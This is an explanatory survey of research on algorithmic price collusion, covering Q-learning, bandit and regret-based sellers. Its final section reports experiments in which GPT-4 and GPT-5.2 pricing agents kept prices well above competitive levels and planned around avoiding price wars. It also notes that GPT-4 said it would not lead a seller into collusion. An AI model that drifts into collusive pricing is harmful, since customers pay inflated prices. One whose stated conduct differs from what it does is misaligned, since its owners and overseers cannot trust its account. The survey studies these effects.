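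The audit provides no direct evidence on this because it used a single discount factor, 0.95. It also covered only one demand formula and one kind of learning agent, and its main results come from a grid of 15 prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used 100 prices with the same amount of training, the collusion index fell to 0.24. Neural networks, which generalise from one price to nearby prices, may have fewer of the weak spots that a planner can exploit.

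The two sets of results are compatible if the agents have learned something cruder than a punishment scheme. Memory and patience let them discover that a simple price cut leads to a period of lower profits. This is enough to deter them, but it would not deter an opponent that could plan several periods ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help deter simple cuts, but conclude that prices stay high mainly because neither agent ever tries the deviations that would pay. They mention correlated errors in the two agents' estimates as one possible cause. Most of these pairs would not meet a strict definition of tacit collusion, but their customers pay the same price whether or not the definition is met.

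### Centuries of practice

With the learning settings at the midpoint of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried in 2020, the agents took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is 97 years if sellers set a new price every hour, or about ten days if they set one every second, which is why Calvano and colleagues mention financial markets, where the result might matter sooner. They add that profits begin to rise long before the agents settle.

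*Artificial Collusion* explains why the process is so slow, again with two prices. A rival that prices at random does not punish, so punishing strategies cannot be an equilibrium until experiments have become fairly rare. At the rate experiments decline in these simulations, this takes 6,633 periods for the grim trigger and 12,308 for win-stay, lose-shift. Both agents must then try the high price in the same period, usually more than once. The chance that both try it at random in a given period is 2 percent at first and less than 0.01 percent by period 40,000.

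Shortening the period in which the algorithms experiment doesn't solve the problem. When den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel made the experimentation fade ten times faster, the share of runs that ended in a punishing equilibrium fell from 46 to 16 percent. When it faded a hundred times faster, the share was 1 percent.

They also point out that this time scale doesn't match the agents' stated goal. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 percent of a seller's total discounted profit. In the first 165 periods, the agents choose almost every price at random. They still earn more than competitive sellers, but only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. When the price range is centred on the competitive price, random pricing earns less than competitive pricing.

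A firm that reprices every hour would have a discount factor much closer to 1. In the two-price market, however, punishing equilibria disappear as the discount factor approaches 1. With 15 prices, the profit gain declines but stays high, which *Artificial Collusion* again attributes to the choice of prices. This explanation isn't settled, because nobody can list all the equilibria of the 15-price market.

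A firm also has to choose Q-learning. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel matched it against Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. They measured profit from the first period onward, using a scale like Δ and a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learning sellers scored 0.49 each. When one of them switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and the other fell to 0.26. A firm would therefore do better by switching to Exp3, unless it expected its rival to switch too, since two Exp3 sellers scored only 0.37 each.

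The simulated sellers also start at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of prices. The June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also notes that sellers would have to make the same choices when they set up their agents. This objection is weaker than the one about time. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel themselves expect the results to survive if firms choose their learning rates independently, within reasonable limits, but they are less sure that the results would survive different starting dates.

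### Training before deployment

Firms could avoid the long wait by training their agents in a simulation, where a session takes seconds. Calvano and colleagues compare this to AlphaGo, the Go program that practised against itself before it faced human champions. But Go has the same rules everywhere, while a pricing agent needs to know how customers will respond to prices. *Artificial Collusion* argues that a firm can learn this only from real sales.

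The rematches add a second difficulty, because an agent trained in a simulation will meet a rival it has never practised with. Calvano and colleagues were somewhat reassured by how quickly their re-paired agents recovered, but recovery still took tens of thousands of periods. If the agents set one price an hour, 40,000 periods would take four and a half years. Part of the speed may also have come from switching off random experiments, which makes a rival easier to learn about, rather than from anything the agents remembered.

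### Faster learning with neural networks

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (October 2026), Kevin Frick replaced the table with soft actor-critic. One neural network, the critic, estimates how profitable each price will be, and another, the actor, chooses prices. Each sale also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the agent experiments more where it is less certain. Frick ran 100 simulations of the usual market for 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices.

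In 36 percent of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut forced at the end of training was unprofitable. In those cases the rival cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back. Most of the profitable cuts raised profit by only a tiny fraction of a percent. When Frick repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods in a row, 83 percent of them were still unprofitable.

These agents learned much faster than the Q-learning agents, but they colluded much less. Their average profit gain was about 30 percent, below the 40 percent that Frick gives as the benchmark for random pricing. The share of unprofitable price cuts is also a doubtful sign of collusion, since it was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Frick did not compute the best full plan against each agent, so the audit's main objection to the 2020 test applies to this one too.

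Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, a method from the same family as those developers use to fine-tune language models. Agents trained this way reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. They did so by charging high prices whatever their rival did, without punishing price cuts.

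## Learning algorithms that cannot punish and still price high

Some pricing programs never receive their rivals' prices or do not store them, so they cannot respond to a rival's price cut with a price war. They can still end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, and in all of them the software wrongly estimates what it would earn by charging less.

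### Experiments that fall into step

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, studied sellers that use a bandit algorithm called UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It gives every price an index:

index = average profit at this price so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods played and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. The seller always charges the price with the highest index. The second term is large for prices the seller has seldom tried, so the seller returns to them now and then. A seller with no competitors will eventually find its best price this way.

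Their simulated market has two sellers with no costs. A's sales are

0.48 − 0.9 p_A + 0.6 p_B

and B's follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. Each seller sees only its own profit, blurred by random noise, and its software treats the effect of the other seller's price as more noise. After two million periods, the median price was 0.47 when the noise was very large and 0.75 when it was very small. The second figure is almost 90 percent of the way to the monopoly price.

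Under the demand formula, A's sales fall by 0.09 if it raises its price by 0.10 while B's price stays the same, but by only 0.03 if B raises its price by the same amount at the same time. When the two prices keep moving together, A's sales records fit the line 0.48 − 0.3p, where p is A's price, and customers look less sensitive to that price than they are. The most profitable price on that line is 0.80.

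Hansen, Misra and Pai proved that two programs with no contact will move their prices together in a market with two possible prices and no noise. An untried price has an infinite index, so each seller tries both prices once in the first two periods. Whether the sellers go in the same order or in opposite orders, their records are identical afterwards. Since they use the same formula, they charge the same price in period 3 and in every later period. Each then sees only what a price earns when the rival charges it too. The high price earns more in that case, so the share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

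*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) extends this result to other bandit algorithms that make no random choices, provided both sellers use the same one, which is a restrictive condition. Random experiments also break the pattern. When the sellers charged a random price 1 percent of the time and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, the median was about 0.41 at every noise level.

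Hansen, Misra and Pai looked for traces of this in price records for 830 popular Amazon products. The prices of the top two sellers were mostly either unrelated or almost perfectly correlated, and the correlation was higher where demand seemed steadier, as in the simulations. Software that tracks competitors doesn't explain the correlation, because the median was highest (0.54) in pairs where earlier researchers had identified neither seller as using such software. But the data don't show what software the sellers used or what their costs were, so the evidence is only suggestive.

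### Estimates that move together

Random experiments are not always enough. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied Q-learning agents that experiment at random forever and remember no past prices. Such an agent's table has only one row, with an estimate for each price. If the agent cares only about current profit, the Q-learning update shrinks to:

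new estimate = old estimate + α × (profit − old estimate)

In one example, two sellers with no costs can each charge 0.50 or 2. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller serves all of it, and the sellers split it equally if their prices match. Each seller earns 1 if both charge 2, and 0.625 if both charge 0.50. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller earns more by charging 0.50 whatever its rival does, but both earn more if both charge 2.

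The run below is invented, with α = 0.2 so that the numbers change quickly. Both sellers have been charging 2 for a long time when A happens to try 0.50.

| Period | Price of A | Price of B | A's estimates afterwards (price 2 / price 0.50) | B's estimates afterwards (price 2 / price 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
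| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

A's experiment with the low price raises its profit, so A switches to that price. B has just earned nothing at 2, so it switches as well. In periods 4 to 6 both sellers earn only 0.625, which lowers their estimates for the low price. Neither tries the high price in those periods, so its estimate stays at 0.80, although charging 2 against a rival at 0.50 would earn nothing. After period 6 both sellers have a higher estimate for the high price than for the low one, and they return to it together. Neither program has any record of what its rival did, so the low prices are not a punishment, though an observer might take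 them for one.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They analysed it most fully in an investment game, another prisoner's dilemma. Two players each hold 2 dollars and decide whether to put the money into a shared pot, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. Keeping the money is always better for the individual. Yet agents that acted at random 10 percent of the time learned to keep it only when g was low, and at higher values they invested most of the time. According to their formula, the cooperative outcome can persist whenever the share of random choices is below

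1 − √((2 − g)/g)

For g = 1.8 this is two thirds, which is far more experimentation than anyone would normally program. The formula assumes that the agents learn in very small steps and start with equal estimates, but simulations without these assumptions gave similar results.

The problem disappears if the agent updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. If both sellers in the table had also revised their estimates for the high price in periods 4 to 6, using the zero profit it would have earned, those estimates would have dropped to 0.41 and both sellers would have stayed at 0.50. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that in any game where one action is best whatever the others do, such learners end up choosing it. This may also explain why random experiments worked for the bandit sellers. Those sellers averaged all their past profits, so a new result changed the estimate more for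 a price they had rarely charged, and the estimates for neglected prices could keep up.

Xu and Zhao (2024) proved in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learning agents without memory eventually reach the competitive price in a broad class of pricing games, as long as they keep experimenting. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. Random trials of unprofitable low prices keep pushing the agents' estimates for those prices back up, which undoes much of what they have learned. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from trying unprofitable prices, the market became competitive within a manageable time. If a patient agent experiments in the usual way, prices may become competitive too late to help any customer.

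### Prices the software never evaluates

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested the effect of directly updating the profit estimate for every price. Two sellers offer an identical product that costs 2 to make, and buyers will pay up to 10. There are 100 possible prices, and the competitive price on this grid is 2.03 or 2.13. The sellers' algorithms have no memory, give no weight to future profit and always charge the price with the highest estimated profit. Their estimates start between 10 and 20, far above any possible profit (optimistic initialisation).

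When the software updated its estimate only for the price it had charged, the median final price over 100 runs was 8.34, and the lowest was 5.06. When it also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, all 100 runs ended at 2.13, after about 105 periods.

The first group got stuck because of bad luck with low prices. Suppose both sellers charge 8.34. They split the market and earn 3.17 each. Undercutting slightly would earn almost twice as much, but a seller may have tried that slightly lower price earlier, when the rival charged even less, and earned nothing. If each seller's estimates of what every other price would earn have fallen below 3.17, both stay at 8.34 forever. High prices are more likely to persist because they earn more when both sellers charge them.

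More competitors reduced the problem. With three sellers the median price was 2.84, and with five only 12 percent of runs ended above the competitive level. This depends on the market, since under logit demand about two thirds of runs with five sellers still ended above it. Random experiments helped only somewhat. With two sellers, the median price was 6.27 when the frequency of experiments fell to 10 percent over 10,000 periods before they stopped, and 4.15 when the final frequency was 40 percent.

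Giving the sellers a little economic knowledge worked better. Asker and colleagues programmed them to assume that a higher price never increases sales. A seller that has sold nothing at 7 can then lower its estimate for 8 without trying it, because it would have sold nothing at 8 either. No run ended above 3.84. Unlike full updating, this method doesn't require the rival's price or the demand curve.

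But full updating does not fully prevent high prices. When Asker and colleagues gave the sellers a memory of the last prices and a discount factor of 0.95, the median price was 6.25 with full updating and 10, the monopoly price, without it. The software can calculate what a different price would have earned today, but not how the rival would have responded tomorrow. Its estimates of those responses can stay wrong indefinitely, and some of the errors affect its pricing in the same way as expecting the rival to retaliate would.

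The inflated starting estimates account for much of the effect in Asker's market, and Calvano and colleagues call such high prices spurious. But poor exploration is a wider problem. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2020), Abada and Lambin simulated battery operators that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Simple learners quickly reached what looked like collusion, and Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy. They found that a regulator could improve the outcome by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the software learns. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) describes a related remedy for auctions, in which simulated bidders paid close to the competitive amount once they learned the highest competing bid and used it to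 update their estimates for all bids.

### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms fit a demand curve to their past prices and sales instead of using bandits or Q-learning. They charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, add the new result to the data and repeat. If the curve leaves out competitors' prices, the firm is setting prices as if it were a monopolist, even though it has competitors.

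In 2015, William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt showed that the prices of two such sellers can settle below, at or above the competitive level, depending on the starting data. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) explain in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that the proof constructs a short price history after which the market stays at a chosen price. The proof therefore shows which prices can last, but not which ones are likely.

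In Baek and colleagues' model, each seller first sets independent random prices and then follows its fitted curve. They proved that prices end above the competitive level if the sellers' average early prices are similar and all lie on the same side of that level. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible starting points meet these conditions. When all sellers start from the same average price, the early experiments are small and the horizon is long, the market stays at that average if it lies between the competitive and monopoly prices. If the average lies outside that range, the market moves to the monopoly price.

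Starting too low can therefore lead to the highest price. In the market of Hansen, Misra and Pai, suppose both sellers make small, independent experiments around 0.20, half the competitive price. Each correctly estimates that its sales fall by 0.09 for every 0.10 it adds to its price, and concludes that it should charge 0.33. Although their experiments were independent, both sellers now raise their prices at the same time, so each sees its sales drop only from 0.42 to 0.38. When each seller refits its demand curve to these data, it gets a slope of about −0.3 instead of −0.9, and a best price of 0.80.

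Baek and colleagues also ran simulations with demand estimates from the Boston rental market, and prices rose above the competitive benchmark across a broad range of starting conditions. They set that benchmark equal to observed rents, so the simulations show what such software could do in a realistic market but aren't evidence that Boston rents are already too high.

The remedy is to keep experimenting with prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that add a random amount to their chosen price in every period. They call a seller "oblivious" if its demand model leaves out competitors' prices and "informed" if it includes them. If all sellers are oblivious and their experiments fade away, chance determines where prices settle. Three simulated runs with identical settings ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and in between.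 Wu and Zeevi proved that prices converge to the competitive level if these sellers keep experimenting at full strength, though they keep losing some revenue to the experiments. Prices also converge to that level when one or more sellers are informed, and the informed sellers avoid this lasting cost.

These proofs assume linear demand and sellers that fit their curves by least squares. They don't rule out high prices among oblivious sellers that stop experimenting early, the case Baek and colleagues studied.

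### What to call it, and whether owners would put up with it

None of this is tacit collusion in the strict sense, because no strategy makes price cuts unprofitable. Asker and colleagues say their result fits no economic definition of collusion. Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion, because from the outside it looks just like a market in which sellers punish each other but cannot observe prices perfectly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports a 2026 proposal by the computer scientist Jason Hartline that some of these outcomes are better understood as non-competitive behaviour by individual sellers.

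Hartline's description seems the most useful for these cases because it points to a flaw in each program, such as leaving the estimates for most prices out of date. An investigator with access to the code could find that flaw without proving that anyone retaliated. But the flaw's effect on customers depends on the other sellers. The UCB algorithm would work perfectly for a real monopolist, and it caused little harm in simulated markets with noisy demand. The Q-learning agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited may or may not belong in the same category, depending on how one reads the evidence on learned punishment.

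A more practical objection is that owners would replace software that misses profitable price cuts. *Artificial Collusion* supports this, since a seller there gained by switching from Q-learning to another algorithm while its rival did not switch. Wu and Zeevi show that modelling competitors is each seller's best choice whatever the others do. Their argument assumes that oblivious sellers experiment more and more, because a seller whose prices vary more than its rivals' learns demand better. The oblivious sellers then earn less than under ordinary competition, so they have a strong reason to start modelling competitors.

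Asker and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In their market, prices average 8.12 if both owners keep the simple software and fall to 2.13 if either one upgrades. Neither owner can gain by upgrading alone, and under logit demand, the owner who upgrades is worse off.

The disagreement is about what happens after an owner switches software. In the market of Hansen, Misra and Pai, two sellers at 0.75 earn about 0.19 each. An owner with new software that detects the opportunity can cut the price to 0.52 and earn 0.24 for as long as the rival stays at 0.75. If the rival's software adapts and the market becomes competitive, each earns 0.144. An owner who runs a short trial will want the new software, while one who expects the rival to adapt may prefer to keep the old. Hansen, Misra and Pai note that sellers may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified", and ask whether competition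 policy should be concerned when all of them choose such software.

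## A proof that high prices need no threats

The high prices in the last section came from software that wrongly estimated what other prices would earn. Economists have tended to assume that sellers who price high are either making this kind of mistake or deterring each other with threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices require neither. In the paper's model, one seller uses a learning algorithm with a strong mathematical guarantee, and the other draws its prices at random without responding to its competitor. Neither seller can gain by switching to other software, and buyers pay far more than the competitive price.

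### Regret and swap regret

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much better a learner would have done, in hindsight, under some alternative rule. Take a market with ten possible prices, from 1 to 10. Production costs nothing, one customer arrives in each round, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. If the prices match, the sellers split it. Suppose B charged 10, 10, 6 and 6 over four rounds, while A charged 3 every time and earned 12. The best single price for A would have been 5, which would have earned 20. A's regret is therefore 8, or 2 per round. In general,

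regret = max over p of Σ u(p, b_t) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

where a_t and b_t are the two prices in round t, and u(p, b) is A's profit from charging p when B charges b.

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever its rival does. One example is exponential weights, which is more likely to pick prices that would have earned more so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that its regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k/n), where h is the highest possible profit in a round, k is the number of prices and n is the number of rounds. In the ten-price market, where h is 9, the bound is 0.27 after 10,000 rounds.

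Suppose A had charged 9, 9, 3 and 3 against the same prices. It would have earned 24, more than any single price could, so it has no ordinary regret. But it could have earned 4 more by replacing each 3 with a 5. This gain is its swap regret, the most it could have added by consistently replacing each price it used with some other price. A no-swap-regret learner also makes swap regret shrink towards zero.

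Both measures take B's past prices as given. They leave out how B might have reacted if A had priced differently, which is what makes a threat work.

### When both sellers learn this way

If both sellers use no-swap-regret learners, prices become competitive. In 2024, Jason Hartline and two graduate students proved this for a broad class of markets, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a short proof for the simple market above.

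Suppose A still charges 10 in a noticeable share of rounds. In those rounds it sells only if B also charges 10, and then it earns 5, when a price of 9 would have earned 9. If B never charges 10 in those rounds, A earns nothing, when even a price of 1 would have earned something. Either way A has swap regret, so both sellers must stop charging 10. The highest price in use is then 9, and the same argument rules out 9, then 8, and so on down to 3. The argument fails at 2, because undercutting to 1 earns no more than splitting the sale at 2. The competitive price in this market is therefore 1 or 2.

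Ordinary no-regret learning isn't enough to guarantee competitive prices. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* proves that two such learners can keep prices arbitrarily high under logit demand if customers have to buy from one of them. It also identifies a condition that is weaker than no swap regret but still ensures competition. The learner only has to stop using any price that did worse than some particular alternative in almost every past round. Two learners of this kind end up within two grid steps of the competitive price in the usual logit market. Exponential weights meets the condition, but patient Q-learners don't, because they may give up profit today to avoid low prices later.

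### The theorem

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked what happens when only one seller learns this way. In their model, two sellers with no costs compete for a fixed number of buyers. Each chooses from k equally spaced prices up to a maximum of 1, which is the monopoly price. The cheaper seller serves every buyer, and each seller can see how the other has been pricing.

The first seller, the learner, commits to any no-regret algorithm. The second, the optimiser, then chooses its software. The theorem requires only that this software earn at least as much against the learner as it would by charging a uniformly random price in every round. Over a long enough period, both sellers earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue, and the average price is at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly price. These fractions don't shrink as the price list becomes finer, while the competitive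 price, at most 2/k, falls towards zero.

The theorem holds even if the optimiser considers only static algorithms. An algorithm is non-responsive if its choice of prices in each round doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, and static if it also uses the same probabilities every round. A static algorithm can't punish a price cut because it can't react to one.

The proof begins with the fact that, in the long run, a no-regret learner almost always charges its best price against a static rival. Suppose B charges 10 half the time and 5 the other half in the ten-price market. A's best price is 9, which earns 4.50 on average. No other price earns more than 4, so A loses at least 0.50 on average in each round it charges something else. Once A's average regret is down to 0.05, it can have charged other prices in at most a tenth of the rounds, and that limit shrinks as its regret does.

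Next, suppose B chooses uniformly at random among all k prices. If A charged half the maximum, it would undercut B almost half the time and earn at least 0.20. A price below 0.20 could never earn that much, so A's best price is at least 0.20. B then makes a sale whenever it draws a price below A's, which happens often enough to guarantee B about 1 percent of the monopoly revenue.

Any optimiser that does at least as well must also leave the learner some profit. Suppose the optimiser earns c per round on average. It must then charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learner could have charged c/2 throughout and earned at least half of c/2 × c/2, or c²/8. Because the learner has no regret, it must earn about that much or more. The average price is the sum of the two sellers' average profits, so it is high too.

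The proven fractions are tiny. When c is 1 percent, the proof guarantees the learner only about a thousandth of a percent of the monopoly revenue. Such guarantees are too small to justify the phrase "monopoly-like prices" in the paper's abstract, but the two sellers can actually earn much more. With a fine price list, an optimiser that picks its prices uniformly at random earns 12.5 percent of the monopoly revenue, and the learner earns 25 percent.

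### Why neither seller switches

The next table shows what happens in the ten-price market when B follows different fixed plans and A learns its best response.

| B's plan | A's price | A's profit | B's profit | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 9 | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Every price equally often | 5 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 10 or 5, half the time each | 9 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 7.00 |
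| 10 (40%), 7 (15%), 5 (20%) or 4 (25%) | 9 | 3.60 | 3.05 | 6.65 |
| Competition (both at 1 or both at 2) | 1 or 2 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 1.00 or 2.00 |

B's high price makes charging 9 worthwhile for A, and B makes its money in the rounds when it undercuts A's price. If B undercut too often, A would do better with a low price.

The best plan is easiest to find when prices can take any value up to 1. Let B charge more than p with probability c/p, for every p between c and 1, and exactly 1 with probability c. A then earns p × c/p = c at any price in that range, and B can make a price just below 1 the most attractive to A by charging 1 very slightly more often. B sells whenever its price is below A's and earns c × ln(1/c) on average. This is largest at c = 1/e (about 0.37), where each seller earns 0.37 and buyers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed nearly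 the same figures for lists of up to 200 prices.

A has no reason to change its software, because B's prices will stay the same whatever A does. All A can do is find the best price against them, and its learner already does that.

Whether B could do better is less obvious. Against A's price of 9, B could charge 8 and make every sale, so its regret under the half-and-half plan is 5.50 per round. But if B kept charging 8, A would learn to charge 7 and B would sell nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use a 2019 theorem showing that, in the long run, no strategy earns more against a no-swap-regret learner than the best static plan. If B uses that plan, each seller therefore does as well as any algorithm could against the other. This holds even if they choose their algorithms at the same time, rather than the learner committing first.

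If A has only the ordinary guarantee, B may earn even more by changing its prices over time. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) constructed a market in which one seller manipulates a learner that relies on average past profits. Both sellers charge prices above the competitive level in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than two no-swap-regret learners would. Neither ends up with ordinary regret, so both would pass a test for it.

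### More sellers and other kinds of demand

The theorem covers only two sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a market with N sellers whose software keeps prices high, using threats if necessary. One seller then goes back to setting prices by hand, which the paper models as no-regret learning. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the price can stay at about (1 + ln N)/N of the monopoly price, and at most a constant factor higher. The formula gives 85 percent for two sellers and 33 percent for ten.

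More learners bring the price down much faster. With M learners in the market, the average price in the long run can't exceed M/e^(M−1) times the monopoly price, whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 74 percent of the monopoly price for two learners, 41 percent for three and 9 percent for five. A static seller therefore has little power over the price when there are many learners. But Collina and colleagues proved that if there is only one learner, and the other sellers know about it and adjust their strategies, the price can stay close to the monopoly level however many sellers there are.

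These results assume identical products. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend their theorem to logit demand, but they assume every buyer buys something. Their competitive benchmark is close to zero only when buyers are extremely sensitive to price.

A simple calculation suggests that prices can also stay high without threats in the standard test market, where customers can choose to buy nothing. If B always charges 1.64, A's best response is about 1.55, compared with the competitive price of 1.473. A earns 0.295 and B earns 0.237, while each would earn 0.223 under competition. The average profit gain is 38 percent, less than half of what the Q-learning agents achieved in 2020. B doesn't need to randomise here, because it keeps some customers even when it is more expensive. But A gains far more than B, so each seller would prefer the other to charge the fixed price.

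### Whether sellers would price this way

A seller could plausibly ignore its rivals. Aaron Roth, who helped prove the theorem, told Quanta Magazine that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", and that this has not historically been illegal. A shop that sets a high price and forgets about it could have the same effect on a competitor's learning software as a shop that planned that effect.

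With identical products, though, the profitable plans are strange. Under the best one, B charges the maximum price more than a third of the time and sells nothing in those rounds. The software also seems to miss easy profits, so B's owner might well abandon it after briefly trying a lower price. Nobody has yet documented a real market with this pair of algorithms.

Wu and Zeevi's finding that sellers do best by modelling their competitors doesn't settle the case of a static seller, because even the sellers in their study who ignore competitors learn from their own sales. A static seller keeps its rival's price high by not learning. If it switched to a no-swap-regret learner like its rival's, both prices would fall to the competitive level and it would earn less.

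Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include cases like theirs. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disagrees, arguing that collusion takes at least two parties and the learner is only responding as well as it can to the market it faces. To the learner, a static competitor looks the same as fixed demand, and any good pricing algorithm would respond the same way. Only the static seller behaves non-competitively, even if doing so maximises its long-run profit.

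Hartline seems right about who is responsible. This view also makes the problem easier to detect, because the static seller's large regret could show up in its sales records, without any evidence about the learner's software. But as Hartline concedes, a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that is manipulating the market from one that has never tried to find a better price.

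## Language models as competing sellers

Some firms already use language models or similar systems to help set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta and Virgin Atlantic, which have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

### The GPT-4 duopoly

In December 2023 and January 2024, Fish and colleagues ran the standard two-seller logit market with GPT-4 setting both prices. In each of 300 periods, each seller's program sent the model the seller's unit cost, a warning against extremely high prices, and a record of both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. The model's reply contained its reasoning, plans and insights for its next turn, and a price. The sellers could not exchange messages, and the prompts did not include the demand formula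 or the fact that the competitor was also software.

The model had instructions to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. One version, P1, added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, P2, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

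Both sellers used the same version in each of its 21 runs. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. Over the last 50 periods, P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average and had a profit gain of 55 percent. P1 sellers charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked P1 agents whether undercutting usually sells more, all 20 answers were yes, so P2 did not work by giving the model new information about demand.

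An owner may find it hard to predict the effect of a change in wording. Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". In theory, impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend more to it.

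The wording of the instructions also affected bidding in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders often bid well below the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value. The average profit fell to 0.6 percent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the average profit gain was only 43 percent. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, the gain would have been almost 90 percent, so in some runs the prices must have been very uneven or much too high.

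### Price wars in the agents' plans

A language model's plans are readable, unlike a Q-table. Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 sellers' plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. P1 agents wrote roughly 60 percent of the 221.

A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its decisions, so Fish and colleagues tested the connection. They returned a run to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its insights and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 trials, the price averaged 0.039 higher than in the original run, about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Fish and colleagues deleted the insights in both tests, so the deletion can't explain why the price rose in one and fell in the other.

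The price-war sentences raised prices by 0.058 for P2 agents but only 0.020 for P1 agents. This suggests that P1 agents were already avoiding price cuts, even when their plans did not mention price wars.

The evidence that these agents punished each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each price depended on the two previous prices. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.01 lower on average, and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. These responses are in the right direction for a reward-punishment scheme but very small. If A cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 for one period, it gains 0.074. If B reacts at the P1 rate and then gradually returns to its old price, A loses less than 0.03 afterwards.

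The estimate comes from ordinary price movements, so a large forced cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. Still, these agents may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rivals would not have started. In that case, their high prices would be closer to what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion than to tacit collusion in the strict sense. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design.

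Nobody knows which part of GPT-4's training led it to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that models pick up such behaviour from public documents about antitrust. If so, each new court case could make the problem slightly worse. Asking the model is also a weak safeguard. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the response was that it would not.

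### Why no long training is needed

Developers train a language model before it sets prices, and its weights stay fixed while it sets them. It learns about a particular market only from its prompt, which contains recent prices and the model's own notes.

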